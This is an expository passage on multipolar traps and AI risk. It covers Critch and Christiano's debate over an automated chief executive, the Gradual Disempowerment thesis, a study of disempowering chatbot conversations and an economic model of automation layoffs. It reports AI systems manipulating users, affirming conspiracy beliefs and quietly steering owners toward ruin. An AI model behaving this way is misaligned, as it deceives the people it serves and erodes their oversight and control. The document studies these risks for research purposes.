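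In Critch's story, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without consulting them. Even if it warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, they tell it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, partly because competition law discourages rivals from making one.

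Christiano considers this chief executive plainly misaligned, because a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while knowingly leading them to their deaths is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch replies that alignment is a matter of degree. He points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, so tiny departures from what people want could add up to a total loss. This is true if errors accumulate, but a system trying to help would look for its errors and correct them.

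They also disagree about how much a firm loses by caring about people. Christiano thinks it loses very little. In his example, one owner invests 95 percent of their income and spends the rest on living well, while everyone else invests 99 percent. He estimates that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the amount invested, the share falls by a little under a third. Either way, the owner is thousands of times richer. Christiano thinks that competition would do more harm through war or a scramble for resources in space, and that people should work on treaties to prevent those.

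Critch expects the disadvantage to be larger early on. A more ruthless business culture could develop in one country, in steps too small to alarm its leaders, and rival countries would copy it to keep up. Christiano asks why ruthless owners would beat owners who care about human flourishing but invest just as much. Critch answers that simple goals such as higher output are easier to bargain over than human values, so the productive parts of rival societies would cooperate with each other better than the societies as a whole would.

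Christiano tests this with the example of American and Chinese widget makers. An American firm that gave away its methods to Chinese rivals would lose to one that sold them, so competition would eliminate the cooperation Critch describes. Critch replies that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained by it. But two firms that cared about people might do the same. Christiano's argument is stronger, because Critch does not show why firms devoted to production would be better than others at making deals.

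Another participant suggested that the dispute depends on how hard it is for people to check what an AI system is doing. If a small team could check this in a few days, the system is only slightly misaligned and the board is giving up an easy safeguard under pressure, as Critch supposes. If checking would take much of the effort that went into training the system, the misalignment is serious and fits Christiano's description. Critch's account therefore holds only if a few days' delay can ruin a company, which is plausible only if its rivals close deals in minutes.

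Christiano's argument requires alignment to mean more than obedience. A system that was only obedient would follow the board's instruction to stop checking in, whereas an aligned one would also understand that the directors want to stay alive and would refuse to interpret the instruction in a way that killed them.

### What obedient AI would do to the trap

In the ten-firm example from the first section, each firm earned 10 with human review, and dropping it saved a firm 3 but cost every firm 1. Suppose more obedient software made fewer errors, so that each firm's decision to drop review cost every firm only 0.2. If all ten dropped it, each would save 3, lose 2 and earn 11. The firms would be better off without review, so there would no longer be a trap.

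A smaller improvement could lead firms to drop review sooner. If each firm's decision to drop review took 0.5 from every firm, a firm would gain 2.5 by dropping it, up from 2. The outcome would be less bad than before, but all ten firms would still end up with 8 instead of 10.

Obedient machines would not prevent damage that their owners knowingly accept. A perfectly obedient machine on one of Alexander's fish farms would switch off the filter as soon as the farmer asked. Critch's firms could exhaust the land and water in the same way, because each owner would gain by carrying on, even while preferring that everyone stop. Obedience to shareholders also does little for people who own no shares and can no longer sell their labour. The 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" extends this worry to culture and the state, and a 2026 economic model covers the case where the displaced workers were also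 the firms' customers.

Honest AI advisers might still help owners and governments negotiate a way out of the race. A participant in the discussion argued that such advisers would tell the leaders of major powers that an unregulated race was going to kill them. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of about $130 trillion, and the AI industry was even more concentrated. These powers had already avoided a nuclear war, and they were few enough to negotiate and rich enough to accept slower growth without falling behind anyone else.

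Critch was less confident, because control could be lost in steps too small to make leaders negotiate. He put the chance that rival cultures would race each other to human extinction this century at 10 percent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3 percent. Another reader described a war in which loyal AI systems that are bad at bargaining persuade their leaders, in good faith, to make hair-trigger threats. The defender of honest advisers answered that any system capable enough for that role should be able to forecast the result, which assumes that the system has good judgement as well as obedience.

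Perfectly obedient machines would therefore remove Critch's trap only where the harm comes from machines making mistakes or deceiving their owners. If the owners choose the harmful action, obedience would speed up the harm unless they could agree to stop and check that the others had stopped.

The two kinds of failure also make each other worse. The same defender of honest advisers thought competition was the main reason anyone would give a poorly aligned system enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Critch agreed with a reader that fixing either alignment or coordination would make both his story and Christiano's much less plausible. Their practical disagreement was mostly about which problem additional researchers should work on. Even Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the risk of failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, a minority of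 the ways humanity might fall short of its potential.

### Owners who accept being replaced

Critch later gave a different explanation for why shareholders would let this happen. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put the chance of human extinction at about 85 percent. He attributed 35 points of this to losing control of one of the first systems with human-level general intelligence, and the other 50 to people gradually handing the economy over to such systems afterwards. He expects 1 to 10 percent of people to tolerate this handover, even though it eventually kills them too. He calls their attitude "successionism", the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity. Obedient AI would not prevent it, because the machines would be obeying these people.

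Critch bases his expectation partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which he concludes that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, feel this way. This is his personal impression, not a survey result. If he is right, the answer to Christiano's question is that some owners would not object. But successionists would then be getting a result they accept, so the trap would catch only everyone else, who would have to match the successionists' pace or lose to them.

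His estimate also requires the other 90 percent or more to fail to stop them. One commenter pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. They would disagree about whether extinction was coming and which policies would prevent it.

Critch wants to strengthen industries that serve humans rather than machines, such as healthcare, agriculture and education, because they have a commercial interest in keeping people alive and could lobby for rules that protect them. He has started a healthcare business himself. Commenters asked how people would maintain such rules without economic or military power, and whether industries that serve machines would take all the resources. Critch replied that people must keep some power over machines to survive, and that patients already have some in healthcare because they are its final customers.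 But healthcare companies compete too, and one that insisted on human managers and suppliers would face the same pressure to automate as any other firm.

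## Gradual loss of human influence over economy, culture and state (2025)

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry in Critch's Production Web, a story about companies, to culture and government. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's labour, spending, attention and consent, and that AI could remove this dependence. They define disempowerment as humans losing the ability to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. In the worst case, people could not secure what they need to survive. Disempowerment could happen without any AI system seeking power or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

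### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. They also influence institutions without trying, because a company needs workers and customers, an army needs soldiers, and a song needs people to sing it. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

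The need to please people, one of Alexander's four restraints on competition, also helps people exert influence deliberately. For example, a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money to withhold.

States have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, and the paper does not claim that present institutions are just. But even the worst regimes needed people to work and fight for them, and those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could remove this last limit.

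### The economy

Most economic activity today is people producing things for other people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at about 60 percent for over a century. Wages pay for most of the spending, so firms have to make what people want to buy.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. AI may be able to do both. A firm can copy an AI system as soon as it has the computers to run it, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers must also follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security for human workers, and few such rules apply to AI. Even the expectation of automation can speed it up. If students and firms think a skill will soon be worthless, they stop investing in it, and employers then have fewer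 skilled people to hire.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment, and a made-up example shows how the first can lead to the second. Suppose people receive and spend all the income in an economy of 100. After automation the economy grows to 2,000, of which people receive 300 from shares and state benefits. They have three times as much money, but they are relatively disempowered, because their share of spending has fallen from 100 percent to 15 and firms have much less reason to serve them. Now suppose the price of land rises in line with total spending, because the amount of land is fixed. Land then costs twenty times as much, and people who spend the same fraction of their income on it can afford only 15 percent as much as before. If the same happens to energy and food, people may struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, which is absolute disempowerment.

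### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as ideas, habits and stories that compete to spread. Until now, all of them have needed people to remember and repeat them. A recipe or a way of settling disputes spreads partly because it helps those who adopt it. Harmful ideas have spread too, but those that ruined their followers tended to disappear when the community failed.

AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to cultural material, so an idea could spread without benefiting people. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody, defensive and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B. Sydney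 did little damage, but it probably spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

People would have reason to accept a culture made mostly by machines, because it is cheap and suits their tastes, and because an AI companion can be more patient than most friends. As more conversation passes through AI, people who avoid it become more isolated. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to produce remarkable work and reach wider audiences, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states where they live.

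A loss of human influence over culture could be hard to notice. Workers know when they have lost their jobs, but culture shapes what people want. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural disempowerment is therefore hard to recognize, because people experience it as a change in their own wishes. This also makes the claim hard to test, since people who welcome a change may look the same whether they were manipulated or changed their minds after thinking it over.

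### The state and the example of oil

A government has a reason to educate workers if it taxes their wages, and to keep recruits loyal if it needs them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive largely because they relied on their citizens. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse to attack the population they come from.

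AI could weaken each of these ties. Governments could tax the profits of AI companies instead of wages. They could use surveillance and autonomous weapons to stop a protest before it grew, without relying on soldiers who might disobey. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, it could become too complicated for citizens to follow without help. Elections might continue, but elected politicians would rely on AI systems to decide which laws to pass, write them and explain existing ones.

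The closest existing comparison is the "rentier state", which lives largely on income from outside, such as oil sales, and depends less on taxing its people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the comparison to AI, arguing that a state that earned most of its revenue by taxing AI would have less reason to look after its citizens.

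Oil states show that a government can become less responsive when it needs its people less, but this is not inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one, which suggests that existing institutions can survive sudden oil wealth. However, Norway still taxes its workers heavily, so it still partly depends on them for revenue. The comparison may also understate the risk from AI, because oil replaces tax revenue but an oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials, whom AI might replace as well.

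### How a loss in one system spreads

Healthy institutions may correct a failing one, as when governments regulate companies and voters remove governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can pass through the same channels. For decades, for example, tobacco companies used their money to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

Repairing one system can also weaken another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can again buy what they need, but they now depend for their living on a government that no longer relies on them for revenue. If the government also regulates AI-made culture to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains power over what voters believe. Giving voters more direct control over the government would help only if nobody was manipulating them.

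These links could also work in people's favour. Citizens who still had money could pay for independent journalism, and well-informed voters could protect their incomes. The paper shows that losses can spread from one system to another, but it does not estimate whether they would spread faster than people could repair them.

### What would remain without rivals

The argument combines two mechanisms. The first is competitive pressure, as firms and states that keep people in charge lose to those that do not. The second is lost bargaining power, since whoever controls the machines no longer needs to offer people much for their cooperation.

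Workers and citizens can lose bargaining power even when their employer or government faces no competition. Suppose a strike would cost a company 100, and the pay rise its workers want would cost 30. The company does better to grant the rise. If machines can do four fifths of the work, the strike costs only 20, and the company does better to refuse. A monopoly would make the same calculation. Likewise, oil money may let a ruler ignore citizens even if no neighbouring state is putting pressure on him.

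Many of the reasons for adopting AI that Kulveit and colleagues list would also remain in a world with a single actor, such as one government over everyone:

| Reason to replace people with AI | Would it remain with a single actor? |
|---|---|
| Rival firms decide faster and at lower cost | No |
| Rival states gain economic or military power | No |
| Administration becomes cheaper and more consistent | Yes |
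| AI officials do not form power bases or refuse orders | Yes |
| AI companions offer more patience and affection | Yes |

A single actor with no rivals, such as a world government, could keep human judges and accept slower courts without losing to anyone. A firm or state with rivals may not have that choice, even if its leaders value human judgement. The result with a single actor depends much more on what that actor wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system that pursued human welfare and had no competitors could also leave people with formal authority but no real power.

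Competition between AI systems can protect people. In the model of *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), very powerful AI systems that can steal from humans compete to take less if people can leave. A system with no rivals also limits what it takes, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing. Both protections depend on people producing something worth taking, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make human work unnecessary.

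The story is therefore a multipolar trap mainly during the transition, when competition might push leaders who would prefer to rely on people to stop doing so. People could not easily reverse the change afterwards because they would have lost their bargaining power. An agreement among rivals could prevent that loss if it came early enough, but ending the competition later would not restore the lost power.

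Whether this is a trap also depends on who loses. If the owners of the machines grow rich and are content, power has moved from most people to a few, and those few are not in a trap. Kulveit and colleagues think that even those nominally in charge could lose control, as their decisions come to rest on advice and systems they cannot understand. Formal authority can outlast real power. British tax officials, for example, collect revenue in the king's name, but he does not decide how much. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so their history only partly supports the idea that power can be lost quietly.

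### Kasirzadeh's accumulating risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2024 paper "Two types of AI existential risk" also makes Grey and Segerie's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. She proposes that many smaller harms from AI could gradually weaken economic and political systems until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These harms, whose combination she calls a "perfect storm", include manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights, according to the summary in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026).

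An accumulating risk need not be a multipolar trap, because the harms can build up without any competitor gaining from them. For example, false information might make people distrust the authorities, and job losses might leave many without savings. A cyberattack on the banks could then cause a panic that a healthier society would have survived. Competition could still produce several of these harms.

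In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose influence without any collapse. The economy could grow, crime could fall and public services could improve while people lost the ability to change any of it. Kasirzadeh's account ends in a breakdown that everyone would notice, so it falls between a slow catastrophe and a sudden one. The two accounts also suggest different precautions. Backup systems and emergency reserves could help a society survive Kasirzadeh's triggering event, but would do little for people whose institutions worked smoothly without their involvement.

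In both accounts, the loss of human influence must be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explicitly defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People can depend on AI without being permanently disempowered, just as a city's residents can depend on their water company and still be able to replace its managers.

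### Evidence from chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of disempowerment in everyday AI use, looked at individuals rather than institutions. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

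The study calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into valuing it less, or write a public comment for them that misrepresents their view.

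A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings.

| What the study measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
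| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their values | 0.018% |

In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs in elaborate conspiracies against them, or wrote romantic messages for them that they apparently sent word for word. Some users later regretted the messages and told Claude "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case in which a user had adopted a value judgement that was not their own, but such a case would be hard to detect from one conversation.

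About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076 percent would mean 76,000 severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. The cause is unclear. Different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

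In one study, users rated conversations with disempowering potential higher than average. This could create a race to the bottom if companies trained their models to earn high ratings and users left chatbots that challenged them. The study did not test this because it covered only one company. In a separate test, scores from a model that Anthropic uses in training neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

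These results provide little evidence about whether humanity is losing control of its institutions. A person can have accurate beliefs and act on their own values but still lose all economic and political influence. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind of disempowerment they measured. They suggest the two could be connected if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work expresses the workers' values less faithfully. Testing that would require data on firms and their decisions. The study also lacks a baseline for how often friends, search engines or horoscopes mislead people.

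### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues both leave out much of how societies respond to technology. In both accounts, he says, feedback loops nearly always make matters worse and people mostly watch. In his view, people would interpret what was happening, form movements and fight back, and countries with different institutions would take different paths. Fear of advanced AI could even cause a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrived.

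Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the rural Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese government's control over companies to produce different results from the looser American approach.

Jedlička's criticism weakens the claim that disempowerment would be smooth and worldwide, but his examples also show the limits of resistance. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers could strike because the studios still needed them, and AI may remove that kind of leverage. Differences between countries could show voters a better alternative, but a more cautious country might also fall behind its rivals. Jedlička does not rule out disempowerment, and he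 accepts that it could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

Another objection is that automation has usually made people better off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls competition a major force for human progress, because it has lowered prices and rewarded useful ideas, but accepts that it might now force automation through whether or not people benefit. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people stayed necessary throughout the history of automation, so that history cannot show what would happen if they were not. The claim that AI will make people unnecessary in every field, including physical work, is itself a forecast.

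Voters and governments could also step in. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI, much more effectively than they could today. The argument is persuasive for harms that people can see and can still stop, such as mass unemployment in a working democracy. A government that still answered to its voters could tax AI companies or require human judges long before people lost control.

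The harm may become obvious only after people have lost much of their power to respond. In the example of the growing economy, people whose income had tripled might not vote to stop automation, even though their share of spending had fallen to 15 percent. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds that governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow ones, until officials no longer have the skill to challenge the machines' decisions. In Sahoo's simulation, the point of no return comes in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures and in 25 to 35 years with them, but these estimates come from a speculative model, not from data about real governments.

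### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. They recommend work in four areas.

Researchers should measure the loss of human influence before it becomes severe. They could track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and count how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. For culture, they could measure how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. For the state, they could track the complexity of new laws and AI's role in courts and security forces. These figures would test the paper's claims much more directly than chatbot transcripts do.

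Governments could also limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets and taxing the revenue they generate. According to the paper, such limits would likely be mostly stopgaps, because companies would have more reason to evade them as AI became more valuable. A firm could obey an oversight rule by paying someone to approve decisions they did not understand.

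A third group of proposals would strengthen people's own influence. These include faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI systems whose work people can understand, better forecasting, and AI delegates that bargain for individuals. Delegates would help people keep up with automated negotiations but could not by themselves replace the leverage people have when they are needed.

Finally, Kulveit and colleagues call for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning ways to keep a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems serving human interests. This is their least developed proposal, and they admit that they lack a convincing picture of success.

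Limits on AI would also need wide international support. If only some countries gave up part of AI's economic benefits to protect human influence, the countries whose people had the least influence could end up with the most powerful economies.

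## Firms that automate away their own customers (2026)

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Laid-off workers are also customers, so if most companies did this, they could all lose sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which competing firms, even with perfect foresight, automate more than is good for their workers or their own profits.

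### How the model works

The model has N identical firms in one industry. Each starts with the same number of tasks, and one worker does each task for a wage w. AI can do a task for c, so automating it saves s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and the cost of integrating AI rises at a constant rate k with the share of tasks they have already automated.

Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products, and owners spend nothing on them. A laid-off worker recovers a fraction η of the lost wage w through a new job or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces demand by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

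In the model, firms produce the same amount whether people or machines do the work. The price adjusts until customers' total spending buys everything on sale, and each of the N firms receives an equal share of that spending. This creates the demand externality that drives the model, because a firm whose layoffs reduce total demand by ℓ loses only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest.

A firm keeps automating until the next task would cost it as much as it saves. If α is the share of tasks it has automated, that point comes when s = ℓ/N + kα, so each firm chooses:

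α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms set one rate together to maximise their total profit, they would count all the lost demand:

α = (s − ℓ) / k

Both rates must lie between 0 and 1. When both are strictly between those limits, the first exceeds the second by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of firms, N.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an example that, scaled to a wage of 100, has an AI cost of 30, a demand loss of 35 per task and k = 100. Seven firms would then each automate 65 percent of their tasks, although they would earn the most if each automated only 35 percent. The trap leaves them earning slightly more than they did before AI, but with only about a quarter of the extra profit they could have had.

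Foresight does not help a firm because its rivals' layoffs lower its profit by the same amount whatever it does. A firm that predicts this loss exactly still cannot reduce it by keeping its own workers. Its best automation rate is therefore the same whatever its rivals choose, which makes that rate a dominant strategy. Reassurance about what rivals will do can help players cooperate in a stag hunt, but it would not change the firm's choice.

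If every task is equally easy to automate, k is zero and each firm automates either everything or nothing. A firm automates everything when s is greater than ℓ/N, but this leaves the firms worse off as a group when s is less than ℓ. They are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when s is between ℓ/N and ℓ.

### A simplified example with ten firms

This example uses made-up numbers and leaves out integration costs. Ten firms each have one task they could automate. A worker does the task for 100 and spends half of that on the industry's products. AI does it for 70, and a laid-off worker finds no other income. Automating one task therefore saves the firm 30 but reduces demand for the industry's products by 50, or 5 per firm.

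If one firm automates, it saves 30 and loses 5, a net gain of 25. The other nine lose 45 between them, so the ten firms together lose 20. If every firm automates, each saves 30 and loses 50, ending up 20 worse off than at the start. A firm that kept its worker while the other nine automated would be 45 worse off.

| Number of firms | Firm's own share of the lost demand | Firm's gain from automating | Effect on all firms together |
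|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −20 | −20 |
| 2 | 25 | 5 | −20 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | −20 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | −20 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 29.5 | −20 |

The trap arises with two or more firms. Firms keep their workers if the number of firms is at most ℓ/s, which here is 50/30, or about 1.7. If AI cost 88, so that automating saved only 12, the threshold would be about 4.2, and firms would all replace their workers only if there were five or more firms.

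In the model, each additional rival makes a firm more willing to destroy demand, even though competition usually benefits customers. A monopolist avoids the trap because it bears the whole loss. Real monopolists often produce less and charge more, but the model rules this out by fixing output. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas contrast their result with that of Beraja and Zorzi, who argued in 2025 that firms automate too much because laid-off workers cannot borrow while they look for new work. That problem would exist even with a single firm, whereas the demand externality exists only when firms compete.

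Better AI can make the trap worse. If machines also produce more than the workers they replace, a firm that automates faster than its rivals takes some of their customers. Each firm therefore automates more, but because they all do, no firm's market share changes.

### Deriving the tax

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for the harm they do to others. A firm that automates a task already bears ℓ/N of the lost demand, so the tax has to cover what its rivals lose:

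tax = ℓ − ℓ/N = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

With ten firms, the tax comes to 45 per task. Automating a task now earns a firm 30 − 5 − 45 = −20, which equals the combined effect on all ten firms, so the firm keeps its worker. The tax does not stop all automation. If AI cost only 20, automating would save 80 per task. The ten firms together would gain 30, and a firm paying the tax would also gain 30, so it would automate.

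When integrating AI is costly, firms automate some tasks and pay tax on them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on retraining. If workers then recovered more of their lost wages, each layoff would destroy less demand and the tax could fall. When AI raises output and also cuts costs, the tax has to be higher to cancel the race for market share.

To collect the tax, a government would need to know how much each firm had automated, which it might estimate from payroll and purchasing records. A country that acted alone could also drive automation abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider border charges like those some governments have designed for carbon.

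### Why the other remedies fall short

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare the tax with five alternatives. Applied to the simplified example, they give these results:

| Remedy | Firm's gain from automating a task | Why the trap remains |
|---|---|---|
| The same basic income for everyone | 25 | Sales rise equally for firms that automate and firms that do not |
| A 40 percent tax on profits | 15 | The tax reduces the gain but cannot turn it into a loss |
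| Half of all profits paid to workers | About 24, before sharing | Workers spend most of the money at rival firms or outside the industry |
| Retraining that recovers a fifth of lost wages | 26 | The firms together still lose 10 per task |
| A voluntary agreement | 25 for a firm that breaks it | No firm wants to be the one that keeps it |

Unlike the tax, retraining makes automation less harmful without slowing it down. In the example, once workers recovered 40 percent of their lost wages, automation would no longer reduce the firms' combined profit. With integration costs, some excess automation remains until workers recover all their lost wages. If they moved into better-paid jobs, the externality would reverse and firms would automate too little, because rivals would receive most of the benefit of the workers' extra spending.

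An agreement among only some of the firms could still help. If seven of the ten kept their workers, each would lose 15 to the other three firms' layoffs, rather than the 20 each loses when all ten automate. The three firms outside the agreement would gain 15 each, so every member would rather be outside it, as on Alexander's lake. Firms also cannot easily see how much a rival has automated, and a rival that has already paid to automate is unlikely to reverse it.

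The result on basic income drew a reply from Scott Santens, who campaigns for the policy, in *Economists just proved UBI can't stop AI layoffs*. He accepts that the trap exists but objects that the model defines the payment as a constant, so it could not affect a firm's decision. He thinks the money would help people retrain or hold out for better jobs, which would raise η. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves warn against treating their result as a verdict on every kind of basic income.

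Santens is right about the definition, but whether the payments would raise η is an empirical question. He cites research on Alaska's dividend, paid yearly to all residents since 1982, which found no effect on total employment and a small rise in part-time work. This suggests the dividend did not discourage people from working, but does not show that laid-off workers recovered more of their wages. Santens would also let automation continue and use a tax to share out the proceeds, whereas Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would use one to slow automation.

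### The Citrini memo

About a week before the paper appeared, a piece of financial fiction called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", by the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah, had told much the same story. It is written as a memo from June 2028. In it, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. The piece is described as "a scenario, not a prediction" in its preface, which is reproduced in OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*.

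In the memo, firms lay off office workers, who then spend less. The firms respond to weaker sales by automating more, creating a loop with "no natural brake" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the memo and ask why rational firms would not restrain themselves. Their externality explains why firms lay off workers who then spend less. It does not explain why weaker sales would lead firms to automate more, because in their basic model a firm's automation rate does not depend on how much it sells.

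The second part has some support elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) reports a warning from Goldman Sachs that firms facing weak demand might automate faster to save on wages. Goldman based this on earlier technological changes, when job losses tended to worsen during recessions.

### Where the savings go

Economists' replies to the memo are also relevant to the model. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, points out that every dollar of output is a dollar of income for someone. If a data centre does the work of 10,000 people, its owners receive the money and spend or save it, and savings can pay for investment. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* similarly argues that a lasting slump requires wages to fall without any compensating rise in investment, government transfers or foreign demand.

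The model covers one industry, and money can leave an industry without leaving the economy. The model is therefore consistent with this accounting rule, but it cannot show that the whole economy would shrink.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test what happens if owners spend some of their profits on the industry's products. In the example, even owners who spent all of the 30 they saved on a task would replace only part of the 50 in lost demand. But the firm also pays 70 for the AI, which goes to chip makers, power companies and software engineers, who have no effect on demand in the model. If they spent half of it on the industry's products, as the workers did, they would restore 35 of the lost demand. Demand would then fall by only 15, less than the 30 the firm saved, and the owners would not be in a trap.

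Very cheap AI can also remove the multipolar trap among firms. In the version where AI costs 20, the firms together gain 30 from each automated task, so full automation maximizes their combined profit. The workers still lose their wages, which leaves a conflict between owners and workers of the kind that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a single industry, which they say understates the problem because layoffs reduce spending everywhere. They are right about the total damage, but because it is spread so widely, no industry could protect itself by agreeing to limit layoffs, and even a monopolist in one industry would have little reason to limit its own. Call-centre employees, for example, spend hardly any of their wages on call centres, so if all call-centre companies agreed to keep their staff, the benefit would go almost entirely to supermarkets, landlords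 and other businesses.

### Prices, new jobs and outside demand

Albrecht replies that falling prices would act as a brake on the loop. When services get cheaper, people can buy more of them or spend the savings on something else. Cash machines, for example, made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers rose. Prices fall in the model too, but firms cannot respond by selling more, because their output is fixed. In the basic version, firms earn less money from the same quantity of goods, and anyone who still has an income can buy more with it.

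New jobs could come from comparative advantage, the principle that people can earn a living doing the work where their disadvantage is smallest. In Albrecht's example, AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at in-person care. To provide the care a person provides in an hour, the AI gives up coding that would take a person ten hours. The person gives up only one hour of coding, so people do the care. This gives them work to sell but does not guarantee that it pays well. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that falling wages remove the incentive to automate only when wages approach the cost of the machine, and by then workers have little to spend.

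Early evidence suggests that displaced workers do not recover quickly. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* describes a Goldman Sachs study of more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. People who, from 2025 onwards, lost jobs highly exposed to AI searched for work about a month longer than other laid-off workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The survey had no question about whether AI had caused the layoff, so Goldman inferred this from the occupation, the industry and whether the employer had eliminated the job.

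Exports can protect one country's firms when local workers lose their wages, because foreign customers keep buying, but this cannot work for every country at once if firms everywhere automate.

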